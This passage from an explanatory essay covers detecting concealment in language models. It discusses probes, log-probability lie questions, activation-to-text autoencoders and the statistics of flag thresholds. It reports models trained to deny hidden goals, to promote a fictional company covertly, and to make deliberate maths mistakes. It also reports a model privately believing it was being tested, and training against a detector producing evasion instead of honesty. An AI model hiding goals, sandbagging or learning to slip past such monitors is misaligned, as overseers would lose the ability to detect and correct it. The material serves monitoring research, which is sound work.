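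A false-alarm rate of 1% per step also adds up over a long run. The three largest agents averaged about 34 steps per run. If false alarms were independent, 29% of honest runs of that length would have at least one. They probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower the figure, but Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in real deployments.

Their results on trained concealment are more encouraging for secondary channels than the earlier ones. They tested eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. For one detector, they asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the log-probabilities of "No" and "Yes". Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The classifier based on unrelated questions had reached only 0.62 on Cooney and colleagues' models. A direct question may now work much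 better, but the two experiments used different honest answers for comparison.

In the newer experiment, the honest answers denied goals that the model did not have, so they were about different subjects from the lies. A detector could therefore have reacted to the subject rather than to the lying. To examine this, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers but not to free users. The same denial is then a lie to an enterprise customer but true to a free user.

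The probe separated the lies to enterprise customers from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997. With free users, true denials about Bird Labs tended to score higher than denials of other goals (AUROC 0.75), so the subject of the denial had some effect. But only 2% of the true denials about Bird Labs crossed the threshold, compared with 94% of the lies, which is good evidence that the probe detected more than the subject. The log-probability score needs the same control before anyone can treat it as equally reliable.

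The probe did poorly on the model trained to make deliberate mistakes in maths, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had the hidden goal at that moment. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, which supports their explanation. But explaining every failure this way would be risky, because then no miss could count as evidence against the probe.

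They also report AUROCs of at least 0.98 for detecting false answers on politically sensitive subjects by models developed in China, except the smallest. Claude Haiku 4.5 read and labeled these answers, and the test excluded those Haiku was unsure about. Anyone with access to a similarly well-informed reader may not need the probe.

Another method translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In their tests, the descriptions revealed facts about users that the model could infer from the conversation, such as their gender, and occasions when Claude Opus 4.6 believed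 it was being tested but did not say so.

For the bakery model, such a description might state that the user is a woman, which would be far more informative than an unusually long or improbable denial. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so a tester has to measure how often they attribute a belief to a model that doesn't hold it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. The tools also need access to activations, which users of a commercial service don't have. For those users, the fair comparison is between a secondary output channel and simply reading the answer and asking the model questions.

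### When training or prompting acts on the cue

A threshold can stop working after someone starts to use it. If a developer penalises every answer that crosses it during training, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer concealing anything or by concealing in a way that gives a lower score, and training rewards both equally. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Cundy and Gleave, *Preference learning with lie detectors can induce honesty or evasion*, whose title names the two outcomes.

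The developer can't tell from the number of flags whether the cue has weakened or fewer answers conceal something. If *d* falls from 2.1 to 1.0 while 100 answers in 10,000 still conceal something, the number of flags falls from 140 to 108. It would fall by the same amount if the cue worked as well as before and only about 20 answers concealed something. To find out which happened, the developer needs to keep a set of answers known to conceal something out of training and check how many the threshold still catches. This test shows only whether the cue still works on the kinds of concealment in that set.

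A developer can penalize high scores without intending to, for example by trying 20 versions of a model and releasing the one with the fewest flags. Other changes to the model can also affect the scores of honest answers. If a new version reasons for longer and its honest answers score 0.3 standard deviations higher, the old threshold gives about 210 false alarms instead of 99. A tester therefore has to set the threshold again for each version.

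Prompts can change a cue more quickly, because an operator can edit a prompt in minutes. Telling a model to avoid every association with a secret even reversed the cue from a story's theme. A tester therefore can't rely on a threshold set under a different prompt.

The other methods can also become less effective. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) warn that monitoring models by reading their reasoning already misses some misbehaviour, and that the ability to do it may be fragile. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also expects that some of the most useful monitoring techniques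 could degrade. If the chain of thought becomes less informative, a cue that adds nothing to it now could become useful, provided that nobody has trained against that cue.

### How much evidence each use needs

Using a cue requires the least evidence when it only decides which answers someone examines more closely. The threshold can then be loose. At a threshold that flags 10% of honest answers, a cue with a *d* of 1.0 selects 1,029 of the 10,000 answers, including 39 of the 100 that conceal something. Choosing the same number at random would find about 10. A cue with a *d* of 0.10 would find 12 among 1,002, which is barely worth the effort.

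Suppose a reviewer then catches 80% of the concealing answers and wrongly accuses 1% of the honest ones. Of the 1,029 answers, the reviewer would accuse 31 correctly and 10 wrongly, so about three-quarters of the accusations would be right. This assumes the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the cue. A reviewer who sees the score or relies on the same feature will tend to repeat the cue's errors.

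OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the case, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. The same layout would suit a secondary cue that takes little compute, if the cue found cases that the probes missed.

Comparing two models needs more evidence about the cue but no verdict on any single answer. If the tester knows how often the threshold flags honest and concealing answers, the share that conceal something is

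(share flagged − false positive rate) / (share of concealing answers caught − false positive rate)

When *d* is 2.1 and the false positive rate is 1%, a model with 1.4% of its answers flagged conceals something in about 1% of all its answers, and a model with 3.0% flagged does so in about 5%. About 1,300 answers from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

This works only if the tester has measured the error rates separately for each model. A completely honest model with a 3% false positive rate would also have 3% of its answers flagged. Reasoning length, theme and punctuation vary between models for reasons unrelated to concealment, so a threshold set on another model could easily produce an error of this size.

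Accusing one answer needs far more. The 29% in the table is an average over all flagged answers, including those with very high scores. For a score exactly *x* standard deviations above the honest mean, the odds of concealment increase by a factor of

e^(dx − d²/2)

With a *d* of 2.1 and a base rate of 1%, an answer that just reaches the threshold exceeded by 1% of honest answers has a 13% chance of concealing something. For that chance to be 95%, an answer would have to score 4.64 standard deviations above the honest mean. Only about 1 in 180 concealing answers would score that high.

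The calculation also assumes that honest answers follow the normal distribution even that far from the mean, where fewer than two in a million should fall. Checking this would take millions of honest answers, and a few unusual questions could make the assumption badly wrong. So when concealment is rare, no threshold on a cue of this strength can justify an accusation by itself. The tester needs evidence of the concealed fact, such as the French endings that showed the bakery model was using the user's gender.
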